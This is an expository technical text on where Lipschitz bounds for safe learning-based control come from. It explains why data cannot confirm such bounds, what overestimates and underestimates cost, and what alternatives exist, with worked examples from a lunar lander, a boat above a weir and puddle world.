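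## Where do the bounds come from, and can data confirm them?

All the guarantees so far assume a valid Lipschitz bound. Strong and colleagues derived the lander's bound from the simulator's equations, but these methods are meant for systems whose equations are unknown. An engineer can still derive a bound from physical limits, calculate the Lipschitz constant of a model whose formula is available, or estimate the constant from samples. Estimation requires the least knowledge of the system, but samples alone can never prove that a bound is high enough.

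### Bounds from physical limits

The lander shows how a derivation from physics works. Its thrusters are fixed to its body, so tilting the lander turns the thrust and changes the acceleration. Let θ be the tilt angle, m the mass, T_p the main thruster's maximum thrust and T_s that of each side thruster. Then

horizontal acceleration = [ −u₁ · T_p · sin θ + (u₃ − u₂) · T_s · cos θ ] / m

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the throttle settings, each between 0 and 1. The published values are m = 1, T_p = 9 and T_s = 3. The engineer needs a limit on how fast this acceleration can change with θ.

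Sine and cosine never change by more than 1 per radian, so if every thruster counts in full, the limit is (T_p + 2T_s)/m = 15. But the side thrusters push in opposite directions, so u₃ − u₂ can't exceed 1 in size and only one of them needs counting. This lowers the limit to 12, the value that Strong and colleagues used. The exact maximum is about 9.5, because the main and side thrusters have their greatest effect at different angles. The same three numbers apply to the vertical acceleration.

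Some methods need a single constant for the whole state instead of a separate limit for each effect. Strong and colleagues obtain it as the largest singular value of the matrix of limits, which is the most that this matrix can stretch any vector. This step adds more slack:

| Derivation | Limit on each acceleration's response to tilt | Constant for the whole state |
|---|---|---|
| All thrusters counted in full | 15 | 21.2 |
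| Opposing side thrusters counted once | 12 | 17.0 |
| Exact maximum | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The matrix allows both accelerations to be most sensitive to tilt at the same moment, but in reality one hardly responds to tilt when the other responds most strongly.

A derivation like this gives a valid limit even if the engineer has only bounds on the physical values. If the mass is at least 0.8 and the thrusts are at most 10 and 3.5, the limit becomes 13.5/0.8, or about 16.9. But the equation must have the right form. If fuel sloshes in the tank or the lander's legs bend, the true dynamics contain terms that the formula leaves out, and the derived limit may be too low.

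### Bounds from a known model

For a linear model, the Lipschitz constant is the norm of the model's matrix. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) test their method on a system that, at each step, adds its velocity to its position and the control to its velocity. The matrix has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and its norm is √3, or about 1.73. For a smooth nonlinear model on a convex region, the constant is the largest norm of the matrix of partial derivatives over the region. This maximum can be hard to find, but any upper limit on it is also a valid Lipschitz constant.

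Yang and colleagues note that users can't calculate the constant exactly in most practical control problems, so they choose some large value instead. A simulator doesn't always help, because if its code is too complicated to analyse, the user can still only sample it at selected points. Even if the constant is exact for the simulator, the real machine may respond more sharply.

### Neural networks

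A trained network is also a known formula, so one can in principle calculate its Lipschitz constant. Many methods require this constant, including the feedback law of Knuth and colleagues, which relies on Lipschitz bounds for two parts of the learned model.

The network's structure gives a quick upper bound on how fast its output can change. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies an activation function, such as ReLU, whose slope never exceeds 1. A layer therefore cannot stretch the difference between two inputs by more than the norm of its matrix, so the product of these norms bounds how much the whole network can stretch it.

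The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, a small network can reproduce its input exactly by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Its first matrix is the column (1, −1) and its second is the row (1, −1). Each has norm √2, so the product is 2, although the true constant is 1. The bound is loose because it assumes that both units can pass on a change at the same time, but one of them is always off. If ten such networks are chained together, the output still equals the input, but the product bound grows to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

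A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units stay active, so its exact Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among the patterns of active units that actually occur. A network with 100 hidden units has about 10³⁰ conceivable patterns. Most never occur, but finding out which ones do is itself hard. *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023) cites a proof that computing a tight bound is NP-hard even for simple networks.

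Between these extremes, Huang lists methods that use convex optimisation or mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers). They give tighter bounds than the product but take much more computation. Knuth and colleagues found that one such method did not scale to their networks, which included a quadrotor model with one hidden layer of 4,000 units, and that faster methods gave looser bounds. They therefore estimated their networks' constants from samples, even though they knew every weight.

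One can estimate a network's Lipschitz constant with little computation by calculating the network's slope at many inputs and keeping the largest. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) refines this method for local estimates by placing its samples unevenly. It is aimed at robustness, meaning how much a small change in input can alter a network's output. The largest slope found at a finite set of inputs is a lower bound on the constant, but a guarantee needs an upper bound.

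### Why recordings cannot confirm a bound

Suppose we record a function of one variable at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each recorded output equals its input. The slope between any two recorded points is exactly 1, so the function must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere. This refutes any proposed bound on the slope below 1.

The recorded data don't show that a slope bound of 1 is high enough. The function could equal x everywhere except between 0.54 and 0.56, where a narrow spike rises by an extra 0.5 and falls back again. The slope on the way up is 51. None of the recorded inputs lies under the spike, so the data are the same with or without it. An extra recording at 0.55 would reveal this spike, but a narrower one would fit between the new points. Any finite number of recordings leaves gaps, and a spike in a gap can be arbitrarily steep.

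The slope between two recordings is an average of the slopes along the line between them, so it can never exceed the true constant, which depends on the steepest place. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that one pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly flat everywhere else.

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states the same limit in statistical terms. Unless every possible input has been sampled, the data give no upper bound on the constant, only a lower confidence bound, a number that the constant exceeds with a chosen probability of at least 1 − α. The paper suggests raising α until this number is likely to be an overestimate. However, α only caps the probability of an overestimate, so raising it allows overestimates without guaranteeing them.

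### The largest slope and a safety factor

The simplest estimator accepts that the largest recorded slope is too low and multiplies it by a safety factor. Huang traces it to Strongin, who introduced it in 1973 for finding the highest or lowest value of a function. For inputs xᵢ with outputs fᵢ:

estimate = r · (the largest value of |fᵢ − fⱼ| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all pairs of recordings)

For smooth functions, a small factor r can be enough. If we sample the sine function at the integers from 0 to 6, the largest slope between samples is about 0.898. The true constant is 1, so any r of at least 1.12 gives a valid bound. For the function with the spike, r would have to be 51. The user cannot tell from either dataset which factor is needed.

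*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) proved a more encouraging result for a related rule, which rounds the largest observed slope up to the next value on a list fixed in advance. If random samples keep coming, the rounded value becomes a valid bound after finitely many of them. The number needed depends on how often the slope between random pairs of samples is steep enough, which depends on the unknown function. The user therefore cannot be sure that the current estimate is valid yet.

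Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate of the constant and lowering it until the method finds a reasonable solution, but never going below the true constant. A user who doesn't know the true constant can't tell when to stop. A smaller constant makes more plans look safe, so finding a reasonable solution is no evidence that the constant is still valid.

Measurement errors can cause the opposite problem by making the slope between nearby recordings far too steep. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) assumes the maximum errors are known, and corrects for them by subtracting twice the maximum output error from each difference in output and adding twice the maximum input error to each distance. This keeps the errors from inflating the slope, but it can also hide real steepness between nearby points.

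### Fitting a limit to the largest slopes

Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, replaced the arbitrary factor with a statistical estimate for functions of one variable. Their method samples many batches of random pairs of points and records the largest slope in each batch. None of these maxima can exceed the true constant, and if they cluster just below some value, that value is probably close to the constant.

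Extreme-value theory makes this precise. As the batches grow, the distribution of their suitably rescaled maxima can approach only three types of curve. One of them, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper end. The probability that a batch maximum is at most w is then

exp( −((γ − w)/α)^β ) for w below γ, and 1 for w at or above γ

Here α sets how widely the maxima spread and β sets the shape of the curve. The upper end, γ, is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

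Knuth and colleagues use this idea for the error of a learned model, with states and controls of any dimension. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs from the trusted domain, calculate the slope of the model error between the two members of each pair, and keep the largest slope.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. The fit gives an estimate of γ and a standard error, which measures how uncertain that estimate is.
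4. Compare the fitted curve with the actual maxima in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between the two. If the p-value is below 0.05, report failure.
5. Otherwise, add a margin to the estimate of γ. For a confidence of 0.975, the margin is 1.96 standard errors.

The paper gives these results for two of its simulated systems:

| System | Samples for the estimate | Fitted limit | Margin | Bound used | p-value of the test |
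|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.118 | 0.56 |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.011 | 0.216 | 0.43 |

The combined confidence for the three constants that the planner requires is 0.975³, or about 0.93, if the estimates use independent samples. Without independence, it is still at least 0.925, because the chance that at least one estimate fails is at most 3 × 0.025 = 0.075.

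### How far to trust the fit

Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 0.975 is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches, and real batches can be small. The 1,000 samples for the 2D system can be split into only 500 pairs that share no sample, enough for 20 batches of 25. Reusing samples in several pairs would allow larger batches, but the slopes would no longer be independent.

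The test in step 4 can reveal a bad fit, but passing it doesn't prove that the curve is right. A p-value of 0.56 means that gaps as large as the observed one would be common if the curve were right. Many other curves might also pass, including some with a higher upper end or no upper end. The test is also lenient because it compares the curve with the same maxima that the researchers used to fit it.

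The margin covers only the uncertainty of the fit, assuming the curve has the right form. For the 2D system, it raises the estimate by just 0.6%. A steep region that no sample has reached does not affect the maxima, so it changes neither the fit nor the margin.

Such a region need not be narrow when there are many inputs. Consider a patch that covers a tenth of the range of every input. With two inputs, it fills a hundredth of the space, and 1,000 random samples would almost certainly include some from it. The quadrotor's model has twelve inputs, counting states and controls, so such a patch fills only 10⁻¹² of the space. A million random samples would have about one chance in a million of including any point from it, and the fit to the samples could still look excellent.

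The extreme-value estimate therefore assumes that the places where the function is steepest resemble the rest of the domain closely enough for ordinary samples to reveal the limit. This is plausible for a smooth model error, and the estimate is much better than a factor picked by feel. But the data don't establish this assumption about the function.

This affects guarantees that appear deterministic, such as the grid-based ones Samari and colleagues describe. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* justifies its assumption of a known constant by citing estimators such as those of Strongin and of Wood and Zhang. If the constant comes from such an estimator, the certificate can be no more certain than the estimate.

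### How many samples does estimation need?

A low estimate is likely whenever the samples miss the steepest place, so the number of samples needed depends on how hard that place is to hit. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses the worst case, in which the function reaches its greatest slope at a single point. To observe nearly that slope, one needs two samples near the point, on opposite sides of it and lined up with the steepest direction. For n random samples of a function with d inputs, the probability that no pair comes close enough is at most

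3 · exp( −n · κ · δ^(2d−1) )

where δ is the permitted shortfall and κ depends only on d. To halve δ at the same level of risk, the formula asks for 2^(2d−1) times as many samples. That is 32 times as many for three inputs and 2,048 times as many for six.

This result gives a number of samples that is enough for one particular estimator. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, studied how many samples any estimator needs. No number is enough if the function can have arbitrarily narrow spikes, so they assume that its second derivatives never exceed a known number K, which limits how fast the slope can change.

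Huang's thesis gives the result in full. Let the inputs fill a cube with sides of length M. Any method that is sure to come within ε of the true constant, measured with the Euclidean norm, needs at least

n = ( M · K / (20 · ε) )^d

samples, even if the measurements are exact and the method may choose where to take them. One can see why by dividing the cube into small cells. If there are more cells than samples, some cell is empty, and the function may be steeper there. How much steeper depends on K and on the width of the cell, so a smaller permitted error requires narrower cells, and their number grows exponentially with d.

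With noisy measurements at random places, the number grows faster still, roughly as 1/ε^(d+4), when the task is to find a point where the slope is almost as steep as the constant. The table shows both effects for an initial error limit of one hundredth of M · K:

| Inputs | Fewest samples, exact measurements | Growth when the error limit halves | The same with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 4 times | about 64 times |
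| 3 | 125 | 8 times | about 128 times |
| 6 | 15,625 | 64 times | about 1,024 times |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 4,096 times | about 65,536 times |

These are the requirements for certainty over every function that satisfies the bound K. An estimator may succeed on a particular function with far fewer samples, but its user wouldn't know that it had succeeded.

Huang and colleagues also built an estimator for which the number of samples needed grows at the same rate as the lower limit, so no method can improve on that rate. It divides the space into cells, fits a flat surface to the samples in each, and returns the steepest slope among these surfaces. Its running time is proportional to the number of samples, whereas Strongin's estimator compares all pairs of samples, so its running time is proportional to the square of that number. In tests with noisy functions, the estimators based on Strongin's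 needed slightly fewer samples for the same accuracy, but the new one took less computing time on every function.

An older guarantee, from the 2020 paper on model invalidation, avoids the exponential growth but limits only how often pairs have a slope above the largest one observed. It requires (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) samples, whatever the number of inputs, where ε is here a fraction of cases and δ a probability of failure. For example, with about 4,600 independent pairs, one can be 99% sure that fewer than one pair in a thousand has a slope above the largest one observed. The function with the spike can easily satisfy this guarantee, because it does not limit how steep those rare pairs are.

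### Confirming a bound with a limit on curvature

If K is valid, data can confirm a Lipschitz bound. Suppose a function of one variable is recorded at points a distance h apart. Its slope anywhere between two neighbouring points differs from the recorded slope between them by at most K · h/2, so the true Lipschitz constant is at most the largest recorded slope plus K · h/2.

In the example with eleven recordings, h is 0.1 and the recorded slope is 1 throughout. If K = 4, the constant is at most 1.2. This value of K also rules out the spike, because its slope would have to climb from 1 to 51 within a distance of 0.01, which requires a second derivative of at least 5,000.

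The K used to confirm a Lipschitz bound is itself a Lipschitz bound, on the function's slope, so data alone can't confirm it either. Recordings of the function can show that a proposed K is too small, but not that it is large enough. K has to come from another source, such as the physical reasoning used for the lander, and an engineer who can derive K that way can often derive the function's Lipschitz bound directly.

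This indirect approach can still be worthwhile because errors in K matter less. With recordings 0.01 apart, even a K of 40, overestimated tenfold, adds only 0.2 to the largest recorded slope. Dense data combined with a crude limit from physics can therefore give a tight Lipschitz bound that neither would give alone. With many inputs, however, collecting such dense recordings is infeasible.

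## What does a loose or false bound cost, and what can replace it?

If a user can't determine the Lipschitz constant exactly and sets the bound too high, every guarantee remains true but is weaker. If the bound is too low, the proof no longer holds, and a guarantee may be false without any sign of this in the data.

The boat above the weir shows how a bound that is too low can certify unsafe positions. At full throttle, the boat moved upstream at 0.4 at position 1 and at 0.7 at position 2, so the slope between the recordings is 0.3. Suppose the crew adopt 0.3 as their bound. The lowest upstream speed the bound allows at the edge of the weir is then 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so they certify every position as safe. But the current may strengthen faster closer to the weir, so that the boat's upstream speed falls by 0.8 per unit below position 1. At position 0.4 its speed is then 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08, and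 it drifts over the weir even at full throttle. A bound of 1 also fits both recordings, and with it the crew would have certified only positions from 0.6 upwards, which are safe.

### What an overestimate costs

Strong and colleagues tested overestimates on their linear-quadratic problem, where the optimal controller's average cost is 2.96. They multiplied all the sensitivity bounds by two and then by four, and each time computed a new controller from the same 500 samples. The table gives its average cost over 1,000 starting states:

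| Data | Correct bounds | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 4.62 | 5.19 (+12%) | 5.53 (+20%) |
| Optimal with noise | 3.21 | 3.35 (+4%) | 3.53 (+10%) |
| Random trajectories | 5.11 | 6.84 (+34%) | 8.24 (+61%) |
| Uniform random | 2.97 | 3.28 (+10%) | 3.68 (+24%) |

Performance therefore declined gradually. On both kinds of random data, the controller with quadrupled bounds still cost about half as much as conservative Q-learning.

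The test was fairly mild, however. The bounds had a separate entry for the effect of each state variable and control on each component of the velocity, and five of the eight entries were zero. Multiplying the bounds by four left those entries at zero, so the controller could still rule out the same effects. The test also measured the cost the controller incurred, not the cost it could guarantee.

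The researchers did not test underestimates. A controller with a slightly low bound might perform better on average because it is less cautious. A user who tunes the bound by watching performance could therefore set it below the true constant.

An overestimate can also change which plan CGRL chooses. Suppose L_f = 1, so each jump is weighted by L_ρ times the number of remaining steps. Plan A has a stitched reward of 10, and its jumps, each multiplied by the number of remaining steps, add up to 0.05. Plan B has a stitched reward of 6, and its jumps add up to 0.01 on the same measure. With L_ρ = 50, the guarantees are 7.5 for A and 5.5 for B, so CGRL picks A. With L_ρ = 200, they are 0 and 4, so it picks B.

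### Puddle world recalculated

The overestimate in puddle world was much larger. Fonteneau and colleagues published the full reward formula, so one can calculate the constant the experiment needed. Each strip of the puddle is a bell-shaped dip, 450 deep, with a standard deviation of 0.0316 across its width. The dip is steepest one standard deviation from its centre, where the slope is 450/0.0316 · e^(−1/2), or about 8,600. Near where the two strips cross, their combined slope reaches a maximum of about 9,100. CGRL used a constant of 1,374,200, about 150 times as large.

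The total penalty also follows from the published grid. The robot starts in the middle of a grid cell, 0.0174 from the nearest recorded states, and this first jump counts 25 times. Each of the other 24 jumps is at least 0.00148 long, and together they count 300 times. The smallest possible penalty is therefore

(25 · 0.0174 + 300 · 0.00148) · L_ρ = 0.879 · L_ρ

| Reward constant | Loss from a final jump of 0.01 | Smallest total penalty |
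|---|---|---|
| 1,374,200, as used | 13,742 | about 1.2 million |
| 9,100, the steepest slope anywhere | 91 | about 8,000 |
| 273, the steepest slope of the reward peak alone | 2.7 | about 240 |

No reward exceeds 32, so 25 rewards total at most 800. CGRL's guarantee was therefore about −1.2 million. Even the worst plan, which moves back and forth in the deepest part of the puddle, returns about −12,900.

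CGRL still chose a good plan because the penalty on the full grid is the same for every plan and so doesn't affect their ranking. Ranking plans correctly requires only the differences between their guarantees to be right, but predicting how much reward a plan will earn requires the values of the guarantees to be right too.

Even with a correct constant of 9,100, the guarantee would be no higher than about −7,200, which is too low to be useful. The constant must be this large for the whole plane because of the steep slopes at the edges of the puddle. Without the puddle, a constant of 273 would be valid everywhere, the best plan would earn about 310, and its guarantee would be positive.

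### Local constants and sensitivity matrices

One remedy is to use a local constant, which has to be valid only in a limited region. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) estimates one for each state variable at every control step. These constants limit how far the next state can be from the next state of the nearest certified neighbour. The paper calls the resulting safety bounds practical and leaves global estimates, which would give stronger guarantees, to future work.

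Local constants are harder to use over many steps. The penalty for an early jump covers two copies of the system until the end of the plan, so a local constant can be used only if both copies stay in the region where it holds. The planner would have to prove this first.

Another remedy is to distinguish between directions. Choi and colleagues describe four forms of bound. For two states that differ by Δx, with Δf the resulting difference in velocity under the same control, they are:

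- a single constant: ‖Δf‖ ≤ L · ‖Δx‖
- one constant per input: ‖Δf‖ ≤ the sum over j of Lⱼ · |Δxⱼ|
- one constant per output: |Δfᵢ| ≤ Lᵢ · ‖Δx‖
- a sensitivity matrix: |Δfᵢ| ≤ the sum over j of Lᵢⱼ · |Δxⱼ|

The lunar lander shows how much the form matters. Its two linear accelerations change by at most 12 per radian of tilt, and its position has no effect on its velocity through the state space. From the lander's published limits, one can calculate the uncertainty that each form leaves when a recording differs from the current state in only one respect:

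| Form of bound | Horizontal position differs by 1 | Tilt differs by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single constant (17.0) | ball of radius 17.0 | ball of radius 1.7 |
| One per input | none | ball of radius 1.7 |
| One per output | up to 12 in each linear acceleration, 1 in three other components | up to 1.2 in each linear acceleration, 0.1 in three other components |
| Matrix | none | up to 1.2 in each linear acceleration, none elsewhere |

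A recording made at one position is equally informative at every other position if the bound uses the matrix, but almost useless a short distance away if it uses a single constant. The matrix also avoids the problem of units, because changing from metres to centimetres shrinks its entries by the same factor by which it increases the differences.

In the linear-quadratic tests with 500 samples, replacing the matrix with one constant for the state and another for the control raised the cost by 1% to 19%, depending on the data, even though both constants were exact.

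Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison for safe sets. In their randomly generated test systems, each component of the velocity is linear in the two state variables, with coefficients that are quadratic polynomials of the two controls, so they could calculate tight bounds from the coefficients. They computed one safe set with the matrix of these bounds, one with a single constant, one with the matrix doubled and one with fewer recordings. Tighter bounds and more data generally enlarged the set. They plotted the sets without giving their volumes, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change matters. They add that the content of the data also had a significant effect.

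However, a matrix requires more knowledge because every entry must be valid, and a matrix for six state variables has 36 entries. Every zero is a strong assumption. If the wind changes with height, for example, the lander's acceleration depends on its position, and the zeros that made distant recordings useful are false.

Strong and colleagues point out that the best of several valid bounds on the Hamiltonian is itself valid, so a user can combine different forms. For example, an engineer who has a rough model with a known maximum error can use the recordings where they are close and the model elsewhere.

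### A Gaussian process instead of a constant

Gaussian processes replace the fixed limit on slope with probabilities. They treat the unknown dynamics as a random function, and a formula called the kernel specifies how strongly its values at nearby points are related. Steep functions are then unlikely, but no slope is impossible. After seeing the data, the process gives a predicted velocity μ and an uncertainty matrix Σ for every state and control. Oh and colleagues use them to build a Hamiltonian for safety problems:

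GP-DDH(x, p) = the maximum over u of [ p · μ(x, u) − β · √(pᵀ Σ(x, u) p) ]

The square root is the standard deviation of the rate p · f(x, u), so β is the number of standard deviations the planner allows for. The maximum covers all controls, including untried ones.

The researchers choose β by simulation. For 90% confidence, they draw 1,000 random functions that fit the data. For each function, they divide its deviation from the prediction by the uncertainty at each point of the solver's grid and record the largest result. They take the 901st smallest of these 1,000 results as β. They also derive a formula for β that is valid between grid points but gives larger values.

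In their first test, where the DDH certified 51.3% of the true safe set, the Gaussian process certified:

| Confidence | β from simulation | β from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.8% | 69.8% |
| 90% | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| 99% | 70.9% | 54.5% |
| 99.9% | 68.3% | 48.7% |

At 99.9% confidence, the version with the formula certified less than the DDH. The test also favoured the Gaussian process because the researchers drew the true dynamics from the same process the method assumed.

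The second test, on a random polynomial system, did not meet that assumption. The Gaussian process certified 92.4% of the true safe set with a kernel that favours very smooth functions and 57.0% with one that allows rougher functions, while the DDH certified 11.4%. All the certified sets lay inside the true one. But the researchers calibrated β on 10,000 of the 100 million combinations of state and control on the solver's grid, and their theorem requires calibration on all of them. The result is encouraging evidence for the method, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

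A poorly chosen kernel can cause the same error as a Lipschitz bound that is too low. A kernel contains a length scale, the distance over which the function's values stay closely related. If it is too long, the method underestimates how fast the dynamics can change. For a fixed kernel, Σ depends only on where the recordings were made, not on the velocities they contain, so surprising measurements don't widen the uncertainty. Oh and colleagues fitted the kernel's settings to the data in the second test, but their guarantee relies on those settings being correct.

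Some Gaussian process methods assume a fixed function instead of a random prior. They require a known bound on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how irregular it is relative to the kernel. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) considers this bound problematic and proposes algorithms that use a Lipschitz bound instead. Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a system through a series of experiments, none of which may break a safety limit. The paper points out that estimating the Lipschitz constant requires experiments that must also be safe, so a user with hard safety limits has to know the bound beforehand. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) likewise assumes a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and argues that this is more intuitive than a bound on the RKHS norm. The Lipschitz constant limits the function's slope, which an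 engineer can relate to physical quantities such as force and mass. Relating an RKHS norm to such quantities is much harder.

### Known equations with unknown parameters

Engineers often know the form of a system's equations but not the numbers in them. Liu and colleagues write the dynamics as

f(x, u) = Θᵀ φ(x, u)

where φ is a known list of features, such as the sine of the tilt angle times the thrust, and Θ is a matrix of unknown parameters. They begin with a Gaussian prior for these parameters and update it with noisy velocity measurements. The result is an ellipsoid that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, here 90%. The parametric DDH uses the worst parameters in this ellipsoid.

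The main advantage is that uncertainty doesn't depend directly on distance from the data. If a boat's speed at position x is a + bx, two accurate measurements at different positions determine a and b, and with them the speed everywhere. A Lipschitz bound would leave more uncertainty with every metre from the nearest measurement.

In a test with two state variables and six unknown parameters, one trajectory of 20 noisy samples was enough to certify a substantial set of states as safe for six seconds. The certified sets lay inside the true ones. When the researchers ignored the uncertainty and used only the average parameters, the sets included unsafe states. However, they had chosen true parameters inside the ellipsoid, so the theory already implied that the certified sets would be correct. The test shows the effect of the uncertainty term, but it doesn't measure how often the true parameters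 fall outside the ellipsoid.

The lander test had a similar advantage because the prior was centred on the true thrust ratios. The method was also more cautious than necessary because it treated all 72 entries of Θ as uncertain, which required an ellipsoid radius of 9.37 standard deviations. Only three ratios were unknown, and a 90% region for three numbers needs a radius of 2.5.

The assumption about the form of the equations is much stronger than a Lipschitz bound. If fuel sloshes in the lander's tank and no feature represents this, no choice of Θ gives the true dynamics. The ellipsoid still shrinks as data accumulate, because its size depends on the features at the recorded points and the assumed noise, not on how well the equations fit. More data can therefore reduce the method's estimated uncertainty even though the model is wrong. A Lipschitz bound remains valid if it is high enough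 to cover the effect of the sloshing.

### Monotonicity

Some systems preserve an order between states as they evolve. For example, if one road network starts with at least as many cars on every road as another, and both use the same traffic signals, it may still have at least as many on every road at every later time. Samari and colleagues call such systems monotone, and their examples include biological systems, chemical reactions and transport networks.

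Monotonicity can replace a Lipschitz bound. If the earlier function, with f(2) = 5 and f(3) = 5.5, never decreases, then f(2.5) must lie between 5 and 5.5. A Lipschitz bound of 3 gave only the range from 4 to 6.5, and the bound had to be 1 to give the same range as monotonicity. Monotonicity can be much weaker away from the data. For example, it implies that f(10) is at least 5.5 but gives no upper limit.

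A single experiment can sometimes establish safety. If a traffic network that starts as full as permitted never exceeds its capacity during an hour of recorded operation, it also won't exceed it during that hour if it starts emptier and runs under the same signals. This works because starting with less traffic never leads to more traffic later, and less traffic never violates a capacity limit. Checking that traffic stays between a minimum and a maximum would require a second experiment that starts from the emptiest permitted state.

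With many state variables, fewer recordings can be compared with the current state. A recording gives a limit only if it is at least as high as the current state in every variable, or at most as high in every variable. For a state at the centre of a cube, half of all random recordings meet this condition in two dimensions, but only one in 32 meets it in six.

As with a Lipschitz bound, data can disprove monotonicity but never confirm it.

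### The scenario approach

The scenario approach needs no knowledge of how fast the dynamics change, but it accepts that a certificate may fail at some states. To find a barrier function, for example, a designer solves an optimisation problem whose conditions must hold at every state. Samari and colleagues explain how to impose them only at N states drawn independently at random. If the problem is convex and the designer can adjust v numbers, it is enough to take

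N ≥ (2/ε) · ( ln(1/δ) + v + 1 )

With confidence 1 − δ, the conditions then fail on at most a fraction ε of states, measured under the distribution from which the designer drew the samples. The confidence level allows for the chance that the samples were unrepresentative, and raising it takes relatively few extra samples. With v = 10 and ε = 1%, a δ of one in a million requires 4,964 samples, and a δ of one in ten billion requires 6,806. By contrast, reducing ε tenfold takes ten times as many samples.

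The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, which is a great advantage over a Lipschitz-based grid. To cover every state with a grid, the sampled conditions must hold with a margin of at least L · r. Here L is a Lipschitz bound on the conditions themselves, and r is the largest distance from any state to a sample. If L = 4 and the margin is 0.2, then r can be at most 0.05. For a cube with sides of length 1, the two approaches need:

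| State variables | Random samples, failure on at most 1% of states | Grid samples, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,964 | 225 |
| 3 | 4,964 | 5,832 |
| 6 | 4,964 | 244,140,625 |

For two variables, the grid gives a stronger guarantee with fewer samples, but for six, only the scenario approach is practical. Combining random samples with a Lipschitz bound gives a guarantee that allows no failures, but it still holds only with the stated confidence, and the samples must cover the space almost as densely as a grid.

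If a guarantee is allowed to fail on 1% of states, the share of runs that fail can be lower or higher than 1%, because the bad states may lie where the system rarely goes or form a narrow band that every trajectory crosses. A controller that pushes the system towards the edge of its certified set may also visit the bad states far more often than random sampling would. Samari and colleagues therefore warn that these guarantees may be unacceptable where a rare violation could be critical.

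Collecting the data is also difficult. Each independent sample requires a separate run of the system, and a grid requires starting the system at prescribed states. Samari and colleagues therefore consider both approaches suited mainly to simulators.

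## What changes when the system is noisy or jumps?

The proofs for CGRL and the DDH assume that measurements are exact and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. They also need a finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out abrupt changes such as a wheel hitting a kerb. If noise has known limits, a planner can widen its intervals to allow for it, which weakens the guarantees but keeps them valid. If noise has no limits, guarantees hold only with some probability or on average. An abrupt change invalidates the guarantees unless the planner knows where it happens or how large it can be.

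### Noise with known limits

*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* considers systems in which random noise, w, affects every step:

next state = f(x, u) + w, where l ≤ w ≤ h

The user must know l and h, but not how likely the values between them are. If a recording shows a next state of 5, the noise may have contributed as much as h, so f may be as low as 5 − h. The paper therefore moves both ends of the noise-free envelope:

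new floor = noise-free floor − h

new ceiling = noise-free ceiling − l

In the earlier example with L = 3, measurements of 5 at 2 and 5.5 at 3 put f(2.5) between 4 and 6.5. If the noise lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the range for f(2.5) widens to 3.8 to 6.7. The next step from 2.5 brings new noise, so the system may end up anywhere from 3.6 to 6.9.

Repeated measurements can remove most of this widening, but only if the noise limits are tight. Suppose the noise stays within ±0.2 and several measurements at one input range from 4.83 to 5.18. The highest implies that f is at least 4.98, and the lowest implies that it is at most 5.03. If the user instead assumes limits of ±0.5, the range for f can never become narrower than 0.6. If the user assumes ±0.1, f would have to be at least 5.08 and at most 4.93, which is impossible, so the user could tell from these data that the assumed limits are too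 narrow.

### A game against the noise

The method divides the state space into cells. For each cell and action, it uses the intervals to make two lists. The possible list contains every cell where the next state might fall. The certain list contains the cells that the noise has some chance of reaching from every point in the starting cell.

For example, suppose f lies between 5.0 and 5.2 throughout a cell and the noise lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The next state is then between 3.5 and 6.7. If the cells are one unit wide, the possible list has four cells, from 3–4 to 6–7. Wherever the system starts in the cell, the noise can take it to any point between 3.7 and 6.5, so 4–5 and 5–6 are on the certain list.

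In the resulting game, the controller chooses an action and an opponent chooses the next cell from the possible list. The opponent could choose the same unhelpful cell forever, which real noise would almost never do, so the game needs a fairness rule. If the controller takes an action from a cell infinitely often, the opponent must choose every cell on the certain list infinitely often. For instance, a car that keeps driving forward may stay in its cell for a few steps, but it must eventually reach the next one.

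Solving the game identifies the cells from which the controller can meet a requirement with probability one, such as returning to a goal again and again without hitting an obstacle. Finite models of random systems usually include the probability of each transition between cells, as Samari and colleagues note, but the game needs only the two lists.

New recordings can only shorten the possible lists and lengthen the certain ones, so they never make a winning cell a losing one. This lets the algorithm update its previous solution instead of solving the game again. In one experiment, a simulated robot moved through a five-room apartment with noise of up to 1.5 in each direction. Each room joined the winning region once the algorithm received data from it. Updating took between 12 and 19 seconds per room, while solving the game again took between 79 and 173 seconds.

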